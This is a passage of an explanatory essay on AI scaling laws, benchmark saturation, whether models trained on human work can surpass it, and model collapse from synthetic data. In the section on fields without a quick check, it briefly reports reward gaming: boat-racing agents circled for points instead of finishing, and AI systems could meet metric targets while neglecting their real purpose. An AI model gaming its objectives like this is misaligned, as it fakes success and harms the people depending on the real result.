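Orion's modest improvement over GPT-4 could be consistent with the scaling laws. GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. According to the corrected Chinchilla law, an increase of that size cuts the reducible loss by a little more than half, while a tenfold increase cuts it by about a third. If Orion used roughly ten times GPT-4's compute, developers should have expected a smaller jump than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They could still reasonably decide that the improvement wasn't worth the money.

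By then they had a cheaper way to improve models. In September 2024 OpenAI had introduced o1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. Noam Brown, a researcher there, had found that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Language models gained far less from thinking time, but enough that the Epoch index and time horizons both began to rise faster in the year when progress had supposedly hit a wall.

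The change did not produce a sudden leap. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought much larger reinforcement learning runs might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. He estimates that horizons doubled every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's contributed to this progress, but none produced a very large jump.

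In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that more compute for initial training was also still improving models. Anthropic's Mythos came out soon after and cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which Todd took as a hint that it was about five times larger. On Anthropic's own version of the index, it showed about six months' worth of progress in two months. Todd thought an unusually large increase in training compute was one of the most likely explanations. If so, Mythos is evidence that capability still rises with scale, but Anthropic couldn't keep repeating a jump that large.

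So the reports of a wall were partly right. One way of using more compute had become poor value, but companies found other ways to use it. The cost of reinforcement learning gives some reason to doubt that they can do so again.

### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord points out that the laws people cite as proof that scaling works also describe very poor returns, which he calls the scaling paradox. A power law's straight line looks like steady progress because it is drawn on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies compute by the same factor.

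Each equal reduction in reducible loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before. With the corrected constants, lowering the loss from 0.16, roughly Chinchilla's, to 0.12 takes about 5 times the compute. Going from 0.12 to 0.08 takes another 10 times, and from 0.08 to 0.04 another 49, for a total of about 2,400 times the original compute. Tests of reasoning show a similar pattern. OpenAI's charts for o1 show its accuracy on a mathematics exam rising in a straight line against compute on a logarithmic axis, so each further gain of, say, ten percentage points takes several times as much compute as the last.

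Ord accepts that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year. But this reduces the compute for every step by the same factor, so each step still takes the same multiple of the compute needed for the one before. He notes that researchers in most of computer science would call a problem with such returns intractable. Investors continued because they could still spend much more, and because a system that could do much of the world's work would be worth almost any price. Revenue may also rise faster than technical quality.

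Ord applied similar reasoning to reinforcement learning. In pretraining, every token gives the model something to learn from. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens before it learns whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that raising the score by the same amount took about twice as many tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute as in inference compute. A gain that needs 100 times the inference compute would then need 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. He concluded that most of the benefit came from teaching models to use longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every run.

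Reinforcement learning did well at first partly because it started with so little compute. Suppose it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining. Multiplying that by ten raises total training compute by only 9%. The next tenfold increase, from 10% to 100%, raises the total by 82%, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 and return to the old seven-month doubling time by 2027. METR's November figures don't show the slowdown yet, though the prediction covers another year.

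Whether returns to compute diminish depends on how they are measured. *METR Time Horizons* reports that effective compute, time horizons and AI companies' revenue have all been growing about tenfold a year. Returns are very poor when measured by loss, but they have recently been roughly proportional when measured by task length or revenue. The essay describes the match as probably a coincidence, and it has held only since 2024. Even so, it shows that a small exponent for loss is not enough to predict how much useful ability the next tenfold increase in compute will add. But even if returns stay proportional, keeping up this pace requires effective compute to grow tenfold every year, and the gains will end when that growth does.

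Falling prices also complicate Ord's argument. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured the cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, faster than the price of electricity, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell. If that continued, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $1,000 in about five and a half years. At the fourfold yearly fall that Genewein and colleagues assume as a minimum, it would take ten years.

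But the newest results are still expensive. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the model took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to top the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks. The model wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median competitor. Ord's steps become much cheaper a year or two after someone first takes them.

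### Why test scores flatten

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, claims to have found the limit directly. Shukla plotted models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against their training compute and fitted an S-shaped curve. The curve passes 90% at about 10^25 operations and levels off near 95%. The gain from a tenfold increase in compute is about 12 percentage points around the 90% mark, about 3 points at ten times that compute, and later less than one. Shukla treats 90% as a stand-in for AGI and concludes that scale alone is no longer the way to reach it.

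Test scores cannot exceed 100%, so they must level off as they approach that limit, even if the models' ability keeps rising. The table below applies Epoch AI's formula to an imaginary series of models that gains exactly 14 index points every year. The models take two tests, one of difficulty 145 and the other 173, and both tests have a slope of 0.2.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
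|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 131 | 145 | 159 | 173 | 187 |
| Easier test | 6% | 50% | 94% | 99.6% | 99.98% |
| Harder test | 0.02% | 0.4% | 6% | 50% | 94% |

The models improve by the same amount every year, but progress seems to collapse after the second year on the easier test and to begin then on the harder one. If the models had stopped improving after year 2, scores on the easier test would look almost the same, and only scores on the harder test would show the difference. Mistakes in a test's answer key make the problem worse, because if 5% of the official answers were wrong, a perfect model would level off at 95%.

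Shukla's method also has problems. The curve is anchored to just two models, and two points can't establish where a curve levels off unless its shape is assumed in advance. Shukla tried several other families of curve and took their agreement as support, but the ones named, such as the Gompertz curve, level off by design too. Shukla also uses the wrong exponent for compute, 0.34, which in the original Chinchilla law describes the effect of model size alone. The corrected figure is about 0.18, which makes the approach to the ceiling slower.

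The threshold of 90% on MMLU-Pro also doesn't work as a definition of AGI, because by that definition scaling would already have produced it. On Shukla's curve, models reach 90% at 10^25 operations, and xAI trained Grok 4 with about 50 times as many.

Saturation still makes a plateau harder to detect. An index built from many tests lasts longer than any one of them, but it too needs a supply of tests that the best models can't yet pass. If test makers fall behind, the index could flatten either because models have stopped improving or because the tests are too easy. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* also lists METR's time horizons as one of the index's components, so the two trends aren't fully independent.

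### The record of forecasts

Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The general public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion in July. Although Todd was more bullish than most, he predicted that the top score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

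Todd's FrontierMath forecast was off by 62 percentage points, but that may represent little more than a year of progress, because scores move fastest in the middle of a test's range. On a test as steep as those in the table, going from 32% to 94% takes about 17.5 index points, or 15 months at the recent pace.

Cotra had a similar experience. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon at year's end would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40 hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and by March she considered her forecasts much too conservative. The time horizon reported in November, a working week, is close to 40 hours, which is surprising but within the range she had allowed for.

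Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. According to a commenter replying to tdo, the accelerating version of the forecast in AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, put the 80% horizon at about four hours by the end of 2025. Opus 4.6 reached about one hour in February 2026. Decades earlier, Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century.

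A long run of underestimates is a good reason to distrust forecasts that progress is about to stop, especially those based on a single disappointing model, and to raise estimates of next year's benchmark scores. But the misses were correlated, because most of the forecasts depended on the same trend. It sped up in 2024, and a forecaster who failed to anticipate that would be wrong on dozens of questions at once. Forecasters who have adjusted to the faster trend could make the opposite mistake if it slows. The questions Todd scored also concerned test results and revenue over a year or two, so underestimates there don't tell us whether scaling can take AI beyond abilities that no existing test measures.

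## Can systems trained on human work surpass it?

A language model learns mainly from text that people wrote. According to the imitation-ceiling argument, a model that predicted this text perfectly would write as people do, with their knowledge and their mistakes, and have nothing left to learn. Its abilities would therefore plateau near human level, however much compute developers added. Steady progress below that level can't refute the argument, because a model approaching the ceiling would improve too.

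### What a perfect imitator would do

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned the argument into a short proof. Suppose several experts answer the same questions, and a model trains on answers drawn from them at random. With unlimited data, it will learn the average of their answer probabilities:

f(y|x) = (f₁(y|x) + f₂(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)) / k

Here x is a question, y is a possible answer and k is the number of experts. If the model draws its answers from these probabilities, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores. If three experts would score 50, 60 and 70, the model's expected score is 60. An average can't exceed the highest score in it, so the model can't beat the best expert on average.

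The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. In real text, doctors write more about medicine and mechanics write more about engines. A model that learns this pattern will answer medical questions as a doctor would and engine questions as a mechanic would, so it could outscore both on an exam covering both subjects.

A language model can also imitate people who are better than average, because it learns from the whole range of people who wrote its training text and picks up the clues that tell them apart. In a chess game, for example, the most probable next move depends on how well the players have played so far, so after a grandmaster's opening moves it is one that a grandmaster would play. The limit of imitation is therefore closer to the level of the best people in the training text than to the average, as long as the prompt makes clear whose work to continue.

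Predicting human text perfectly would require more ability than its writers had. A scientist who reports a measurement copies it from an instrument, but a model predicting that number has to work it out from the rest of the paper. A model that always succeeded would be far better at science than any person. Training on prediction may never make real models this capable, because such numbers make up little of the text and failing to predict them adds little to the loss.

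### When averaging beats every expert

Suppose three people each answer 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. All three will be right 34.3% of the time and exactly two 44.1% of the time, so a majority vote will be right 78.4% of the time. With 11 people the figure is 92%, and with 101 it is over 99.99%. The majority vote is more accurate than any one member because members agree when they are right and usually make their mistakes on different questions.

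Lowering a language model's temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects its output, can have an effect similar to such a vote. At temperature 1, the model picks each token with the probability it has learned. At any other temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Low temperatures therefore make the most probable token more likely to be picked.

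The table shows the effect in two imaginary chess positions. In both, the players in the training data find the best move 40% of the time. The other 60% of their moves are split equally among three blunders in the first position, but are all the same tempting blunder in the second.

| Temperature | Chance of best move, mistakes differ | Chance of best move, mistake shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
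| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.7% |

Lowering the temperature makes the model much better than its teachers if their mistakes differ, but it makes the model much worse if they all make the same mistake.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess games from the website Lichess. They trained small models, with 50 million parameters each, to predict the next move. Each model trained only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included the moves and result of each game, but no boards, player ratings or rules. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three of its weaker levels.

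At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always plays its most probable move, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though another passage in the paper puts the 1000-capped model nearer 1450. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should expect to score about 95%, so the 1000-capped model was far better than anyone it had learned from. The gain came mostly from avoiding blunders in a few important positions. Low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions.

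The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its teachers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. The better players would then share their remaining mistakes. Players in the 1500 dataset varied less in their choice of moves, which fits this explanation. But that comparison covers just three datasets and only positions that occur many times, so it is only suggestive.

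The experiment therefore refutes the simplest form of the imitation ceiling but supports a weaker one. A model can surpass everyone it learned from by removing their individual errors, but the errors they share still limit it. Zhang and colleagues also warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could have devised.

### Learning from results

AlphaZero avoided the ceiling of human skill by learning only from games against itself instead of copying human games. Its neural network at first chose moves roughly at random. In each position, the network picked out promising moves and estimated who would win. A search then looked ahead from those moves and usually found a better one than the network's first choice. After each game, training adjusted the network to favor the moves the search had chosen and to predict the actual winner, so the next search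 started from better candidate moves.

Developers now combine imitation with this kind of learning by following pretraining with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Transformer attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use to this stage, though most of what the models know still comes from human text.

Pretraining and reinforcement learning depend on each other. In reinforcement learning, a checker can reward a correct proof that no person has written, which training by imitation cannot do. But it can reward only what the model produces. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, then 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success. If it succeeds once in a billion attempts, the chance is one in a million. Pretraining on human work makes success frequent enough for reinforcement learning to begin. As the model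 learns to solve easier problems reliably, it starts to solve some harder ones often enough to learn from them.

Developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. A model trained this way can learn to write better answers than its raters could, because many people can recognise a good joke or a clear explanation that they could not have written. The training cannot reliably improve the model past the point where raters can tell which answers are better, and if the raters share a false belief, they will reward answers that repeat it.

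### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics suits this approach because proofs are hard to find but easy for a computer to check when written in a formal language such as Lean. SciLogs' *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* describes how AlphaProof, which combined a language model with reinforcement learning, solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof took three days, and people first had to translate the problems into formal language. A year later, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary language, within the competition's time limits.

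Olympiad problems have known answers, so success on them did not mean that AI would make important advances in research, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) observed. In June 2026, the best model solved only six or seven of ten research-level problems in a new test (Howlett, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, 2026).

Then, in October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. It concerns focusing waves, which can become extremely concentrated, but only briefly, so at a typical moment they are far less concentrated than at their peak. People had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and the AI proof covers every dimension. It also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space can contain a needle pointing in every direction. People had settled the three-dimensional case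 of that conjecture only in 2025. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reported that the key step was a newly constructed auxiliary equation. OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and a Lean version the next day.

The same release contained even stronger evidence against the ceiling. The exponential time hypothesis puts a limit on how quickly any algorithm can decide whether a logical formula can be made true. Most researchers believed it, and hundreds of papers assumed it. OpenAI's system proved it false and checked the proof in Lean, a proof checker whose results don't depend on how many people believe something. Averaging the experts' opinions would have reproduced their mistake.

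In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is the most famous problem in number theory and describes how closely the count of prime numbers follows a smooth curve. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the accepted statement of the hypothesis rather than an easier one, and several separately written programs checked the logic. Another check, Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

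Nobody had a proof of either conjecture for a model to copy, so systems that start from human work can surpass it. But these systems learned from results as well as text, so the proofs don't show that imitation alone would have been enough.

They also differ in how much evidence they give about AI working without people. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, relays a contrast between Alpöge, who provided expert guidance for months, and the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge steered the work towards a setting that resembled a simpler problem, and Claude found much of the argument from there. The Riemann proof is therefore better evidence of what an expert and a model can do together.

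Proving a theorem is also different from explaining it. Torres reports that written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide, but as of November 22 the guide still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asks outside experts to organize efforts to understand them.

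### Concepts that people have not formed

The new proofs rely heavily on ideas that people developed. Torres cites a number theorist who said that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. AI may therefore still face a higher ceiling, known as the abstraction barrier, where it can solve any problem that can be solved with existing concepts but depends on people to form new ones.

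The search for unusual elliptic curves illustrates how systems trained on human work could surpass it. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Mathematicians study its rational points, where x and y are both fractions. On some curves, simple geometric rules generate infinitely many rational points from a single one. Other curves need several independent starting points, and the number needed is called the curve's rank. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

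In 2006 the mathematician Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28. People took another 18 years to reach 29. In August 2026, Alpöge and Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within a few days, with a relatively simple prompt, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. By November, searchers had examined roughly 10 billion billion curves and found three of rank at least 32.

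But Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported on November 19 that all the new curves came from a technique Elkies invented in 2006, which involves slicing a particular geometric surface in the right way. The engineer Samuel Li has since found several other suitable surfaces, but the search still relies on Elkies's method. Two of the record holders said that deciding whether ranks have a limit would take a new idea, and that no person or computer seemed to have one.

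This is weak evidence for a barrier specific to AI, since people haven't found the idea either. It does show that a run of new records can come from applying an old idea billions of times, so records alone can't establish that AI is forming new concepts. The column appeared under a headline about AI's current limits one day before Alpöge released the Riemann proof.

Yuan Cao, the researcher who compares a language model to a net with holes, gives a reason to expect a barrier to surpassing human work. He thinks a trained model can only recombine what it has already stored, because its parameters are fixed. People, in his view, think with a web of concepts that they keep revising, which may be how our ancestors arrived at numbers and entropy.

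People also build new concepts from old ones, which is a problem for this argument. Entropy, for example, is defined in terms of earlier ideas, and a model can write down a new definition and reason with it without changing its parameters. The auxiliary equation in the local smoothing proof was new in this modest sense. It is harder to judge whether a model can tell which of the many possible definitions are worth having, because today's models have already read about the ones that people found useful.

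Demis Hassabis has proposed a test that would avoid this problem. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. Many of the ideas and observations it would need were already known, including special relativity, the mathematics of curved space and an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, but the model would have to recognize that they were connected.

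A success would be strong evidence against the abstraction barrier if the training data contained no later writing and the experimenters did not hint at the answer in their prompts. The evidence would be weaker if the model wrote a million theories and physicists who knew the answer picked out the right one, because the physicists would have contributed much of the discovery.

A failure would be harder to interpret. People had written far less by 1911 than today's models train on, so the model might fail because it had too little data. Most physicists also never invent a theory like general relativity, so a model could fail the test and still outperform nearly everyone.

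### Fields without a quick check

Superintelligence would also have to surpass people in fields where nobody can check an answer quickly. In October, for example, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together, has a rigorous mathematical basis. 杨 reports that OpenAI left this proof to expert review, which is much slower than the Lean checks it used for the other two results in the release.

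Experiments can provide the check in much of science, but they limit how many attempts a model can learn from. A laboratory that tests 100 compounds a week will produce about 5,200 results a year. Simulations are faster, but a model can learn to exploit their errors. In an early OpenAI experiment described in Transformer, agents learning to race boats drove in circles to collect points and never tried to finish. Hospitals and power grids also have many targets that an AI system could meet while neglecting their real purpose.

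Other tasks have no agreed answer. People can still learn when it is unclear which action led to a result, but Transformer reports that models struggle to do so. The models' weak results on METR's November tests of judgment are consistent with this.

Some skills may carry over anyway. A model that has learned from mathematics to break a problem into parts and notice its own mistakes could do the same with a legal argument. A computer can also check parts of many jobs, such as the calculations in a business plan. Zhang and colleagues found that sampling at low temperature improved language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions, so averaging out individual errors can help outside games too.

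None of these routes replaces a reliable check on the final answer. In politics, management or ethics, a model that relied on them might still outperform most individual experts by being better read and making fewer careless mistakes. But it would probably repeat any mistake that the experts all shared.

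## Does training on machine-made data degrade models?

Developers could use up most public human-written text within a few years, and language models already write a growing share of the web, so future models will learn partly from the output of earlier ones. In the simplest mathematical models of this process, each generation of AI is worse than the last. Whether real systems degrade in the same way depends mostly on which data developers keep and discard.

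### How much human text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the supply of web text from the size of Google's index, which covers about 250 billion pages. Each page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, the paper puts the indexed web at about 510 trillion tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues then adjusted their estimate for quality and repetition. They think only 10 to 40% of web text is good enough to train on after duplicates are removed. But they also think training on the same text several times can be worth as much as having up to five times more text. These adjustments give an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, for which Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

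The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion, the whole stock, in just under four years. The paper's median estimate for when the stock will be used up is 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Training a model on all of it at the Chinchilla ratio of parameters to data would take about 5 × 10^28 operations, a hundred times as many as Grok 4 took. Developers who train smaller models on more text than that ratio calls for would run out sooner.

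Running out of text would slow progress without making models worse. In the corrected Chinchilla law, the part of the predicted loss due to limited data is about 0.011 at 300 trillion tokens, compared with 0.075 for Chinchilla. Developers could still reduce the part due to limited model size by building larger models, but the 0.011 would remain. If the formula holds at that scale, developers will have gained most of what more text can offer by the time the text runs out.

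Other data could also take its place. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, though nobody knows how much a language model would gain from them. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome the shortage "relatively smoothly" with data that AI systems generate by acting in simulations and in the real world.

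### How much of the web machines write

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of web pages contained text written or revised by a language model by August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text used to train language models. They corrected for AI detectors' errors, partly by running the detectors on pages from before 2022, when nearly every page flagged as AI-written had to be a false positive. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

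Most of the growth comes from poorly connected sites. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages from the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages from the least connected, which include many small-business and personal sites. A developer who favours well-connected sites will therefore collect less machine text than the overall figure suggests, but still a substantial amount.

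Other counts differ because they measure different things. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on 35% of pages published since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, but on only about 10% of all pages, because most of the web is older than that, according to The Next Web (2026). Graphite, a search-marketing firm, found that AI was the main author of about half of new English-language articles in early 2025, and that this share had barely changed a year later. Even if the share of new articles stays flat, AI's share of all pages will keep rising as new pages are added. It is still smaller than some people expected. A 2022 Europol report, cited in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

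Scientific writing shows the same pressure. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv announced a stricter limit of two papers a month for each submitter, as a "stopgap" while it works out how to handle papers written with AI. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that large collaborations could get around the limit by taking turns to submit. Submissions rose again in October, to about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). These numbers don't measure how much of the text is machine-made or how much of the research is bad, since AI also helps people finish good papers faster.

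### A bell curve that learns from itself

Model collapse is easiest to follow in a model that learns only two numbers. A bell curve has a centre, the mean, and a width, which statisticians measure by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose that people's heights follow a bell curve and a program tries to learn it:

1. The program measures n people and calculates their mean and variance, which define its own bell curve.
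2. It throws the measurements away and draws n artificial heights from that curve.
3. It fits a new curve to the artificial heights, throws them away, and repeats.

On average, each new curve is slightly too narrow. The program measures distances from the mean of its sample, and that mean always lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. Adding up the squared distances from the sample mean gives the same total as adding up those from the true mean and then subtracting n times the squared gap between the two means. If the true variance is V, the total from the true mean averages nV and the squared gap averages V/n. The difference averages nV − V, or (n − 1)V. Dividing by n gives

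expected variance of the next curve = V × (n − 1)/n

With n = 100, each generation keeps 99% of the variance on average, so about 37% is left after 100 generations (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

| Samples per generation | Variance left after 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.003% | Practically none |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

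These averages understate how much variance a typical run loses, because they are pulled up by a few runs in which the variance grows by chance. With 100 samples, a typical run has only about 13% of its variance left after 100 generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse by what happens in a single run, since nobody can afford to train many chains of large language models and average the results.

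Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, and the expected variance then stays constant. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run, with probability 1, because random gains and losses multiply. A quantity that is equally likely to rise or fall by half keeps the same average, but one rise and one fall leave only 75% of it. With 100 samples per generation, a typical run loses nearly two-thirds of its variance in 100 generations.

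When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare things disappear first. Imagine a model that only counts the words in a text, then writes a new text of the same length by drawing words at random in proportion to those counts. A word that appeared once in the original has about a 37% chance of being missing from the first copy, however long the text is. If each later copy is made only from the one before it, a missing word never returns.

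Total collapse takes far longer. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) calculated that in such a counting model, the number of generations before only one word is left grows in proportion to the amount of data. They concluded that with as much text as the web contains, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Their estimate is too reassuring for language models, which do more than count. Shumailov and colleagues explain that a network may be too simple to represent the data, or training may fail to find the best fit, and more data does not remove either error.

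### Nine generations of a language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small Meta language model with 125 million parameters. They measured its perplexity, which is effectively the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Further training on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, lowered the model's perplexity on that collection from 115 to 34.

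The team then had this model generate a continuation of each 64-token block of the articles, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset, had that model generate another, and continued for nine generations. They ran the whole experiment five times.

In one experiment, when each new model trained only on the previous model's output, with none of the original articles, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When a random 10% of the original articles was mixed in at every generation, performance fell only slightly. However, the models in this second group also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, which may account for some of the difference.

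Even the worst of these models still predicted Wikipedia text much better than OPT-125m had before it was trained on any of the articles, so the later generations kept part of what the first one learned. The method used to generate text probably added to the decline. The team used a search for highly probable continuations, which reduces variety even if the model is perfect. They also penalized repetition to check that repeated phrases weren't causing the collapse, but this made the later models worse.

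### Adding data instead of replacing it

The experiment's harshest condition is that each generation's data replace the previous generation's. In practice, older web data remain available after a model is trained. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore tested both replacing the old data and adding to them in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They trained a series of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories. Each model wrote as many new stories as the original dataset contained. The next model then trained either on only those new stories or on all the stories so far, including the originals.

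When each generation's data replaced the earlier data, loss on the original kind of story rose from generation to generation. When the new data was added to the old, loss stayed level or fell for every model size tested. Loss rose faster when the models generated text at a low temperature, which also makes their output less varied. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment, so it tested whether successive models stay close to their starting data, and the result doesn't depend on people having written that data.

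Accumulation also kept the error roughly constant in models that generate the shapes of molecules. In models that generate faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it. The faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses.

To explain the difference, Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed a chain of models that fit straight-line relationships to data. Each generation adds fresh random noise. If the developer replaces the data, every generation's noise passes on in full, so the error after n generations is n times the first model's error. If the developer adds the new batch to the old ones, the batch from generation i makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives. That divides the effect of its noise by i, and the squared error it causes by i². The total is

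error = first error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, however many terms it has. The table sets the first model's error at 1. It also includes a case where the developer discards the old data but makes each new artificial dataset larger, and a case where people supply a new batch of data every time.

| Generation | Replace the data | Replace with ever larger artificial datasets | Add artificial data | Add new human data |
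|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | About 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | About 0.01 |

Keeping the old data prevents decay in this model, but training on artificial data does not improve it. A hundred batches of human data would have cut the error about a hundredfold, while adding 99 artificial batches to one human batch raises it by 63%. The artificial batches contribute only noise beyond what the first batch contained. This result suggests that scaling with artificial data leads to a plateau.

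*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the bound to other statistical models, but *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites later work showing that accumulating data prevents collapse only if the models are mathematically well behaved.

### How small a share does harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *Strong Model Collapse* that if as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic, enlarging the dataset may no longer improve the model. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a lower figure, 0.1%, for the same work.

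Their mathematics makes the claim less alarming. In the simplest version, with a very large dataset, the synthetic data add an error of about

p² × mismatch

where p is the synthetic share and the mismatch measures how far the synthetic data differ from the real data. More data cannot remove this error unless the share itself shrinks towards zero. But with a share of 1%, it is only one ten-thousandth of the mismatch. With 10% it is a hundredth, and with 24%, the current figure for web pages, it is about 6%. A small share therefore sets a limit that a model will notice only after almost all its other errors are gone.

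Dohmatob and colleagues also found that poor synthetic data can harm larger models more than smaller ones. In their theory, this can reverse once a model is large enough relative to its dataset, but some of the harm remains. Their experiments on GPT-2 and small image networks support the theory, but it is still unclear how it applies to the largest models.

Their result is compatible with Gerstgrasser's, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. Theirs concerns whether more data keep helping, and Gerstgrasser's concerns whether errors grow without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, including any rise in error, an unlimited rise in error, a loss of variety, the disappearance of rare cases, and a change in the scaling law. In one image experiment, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran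 it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse.

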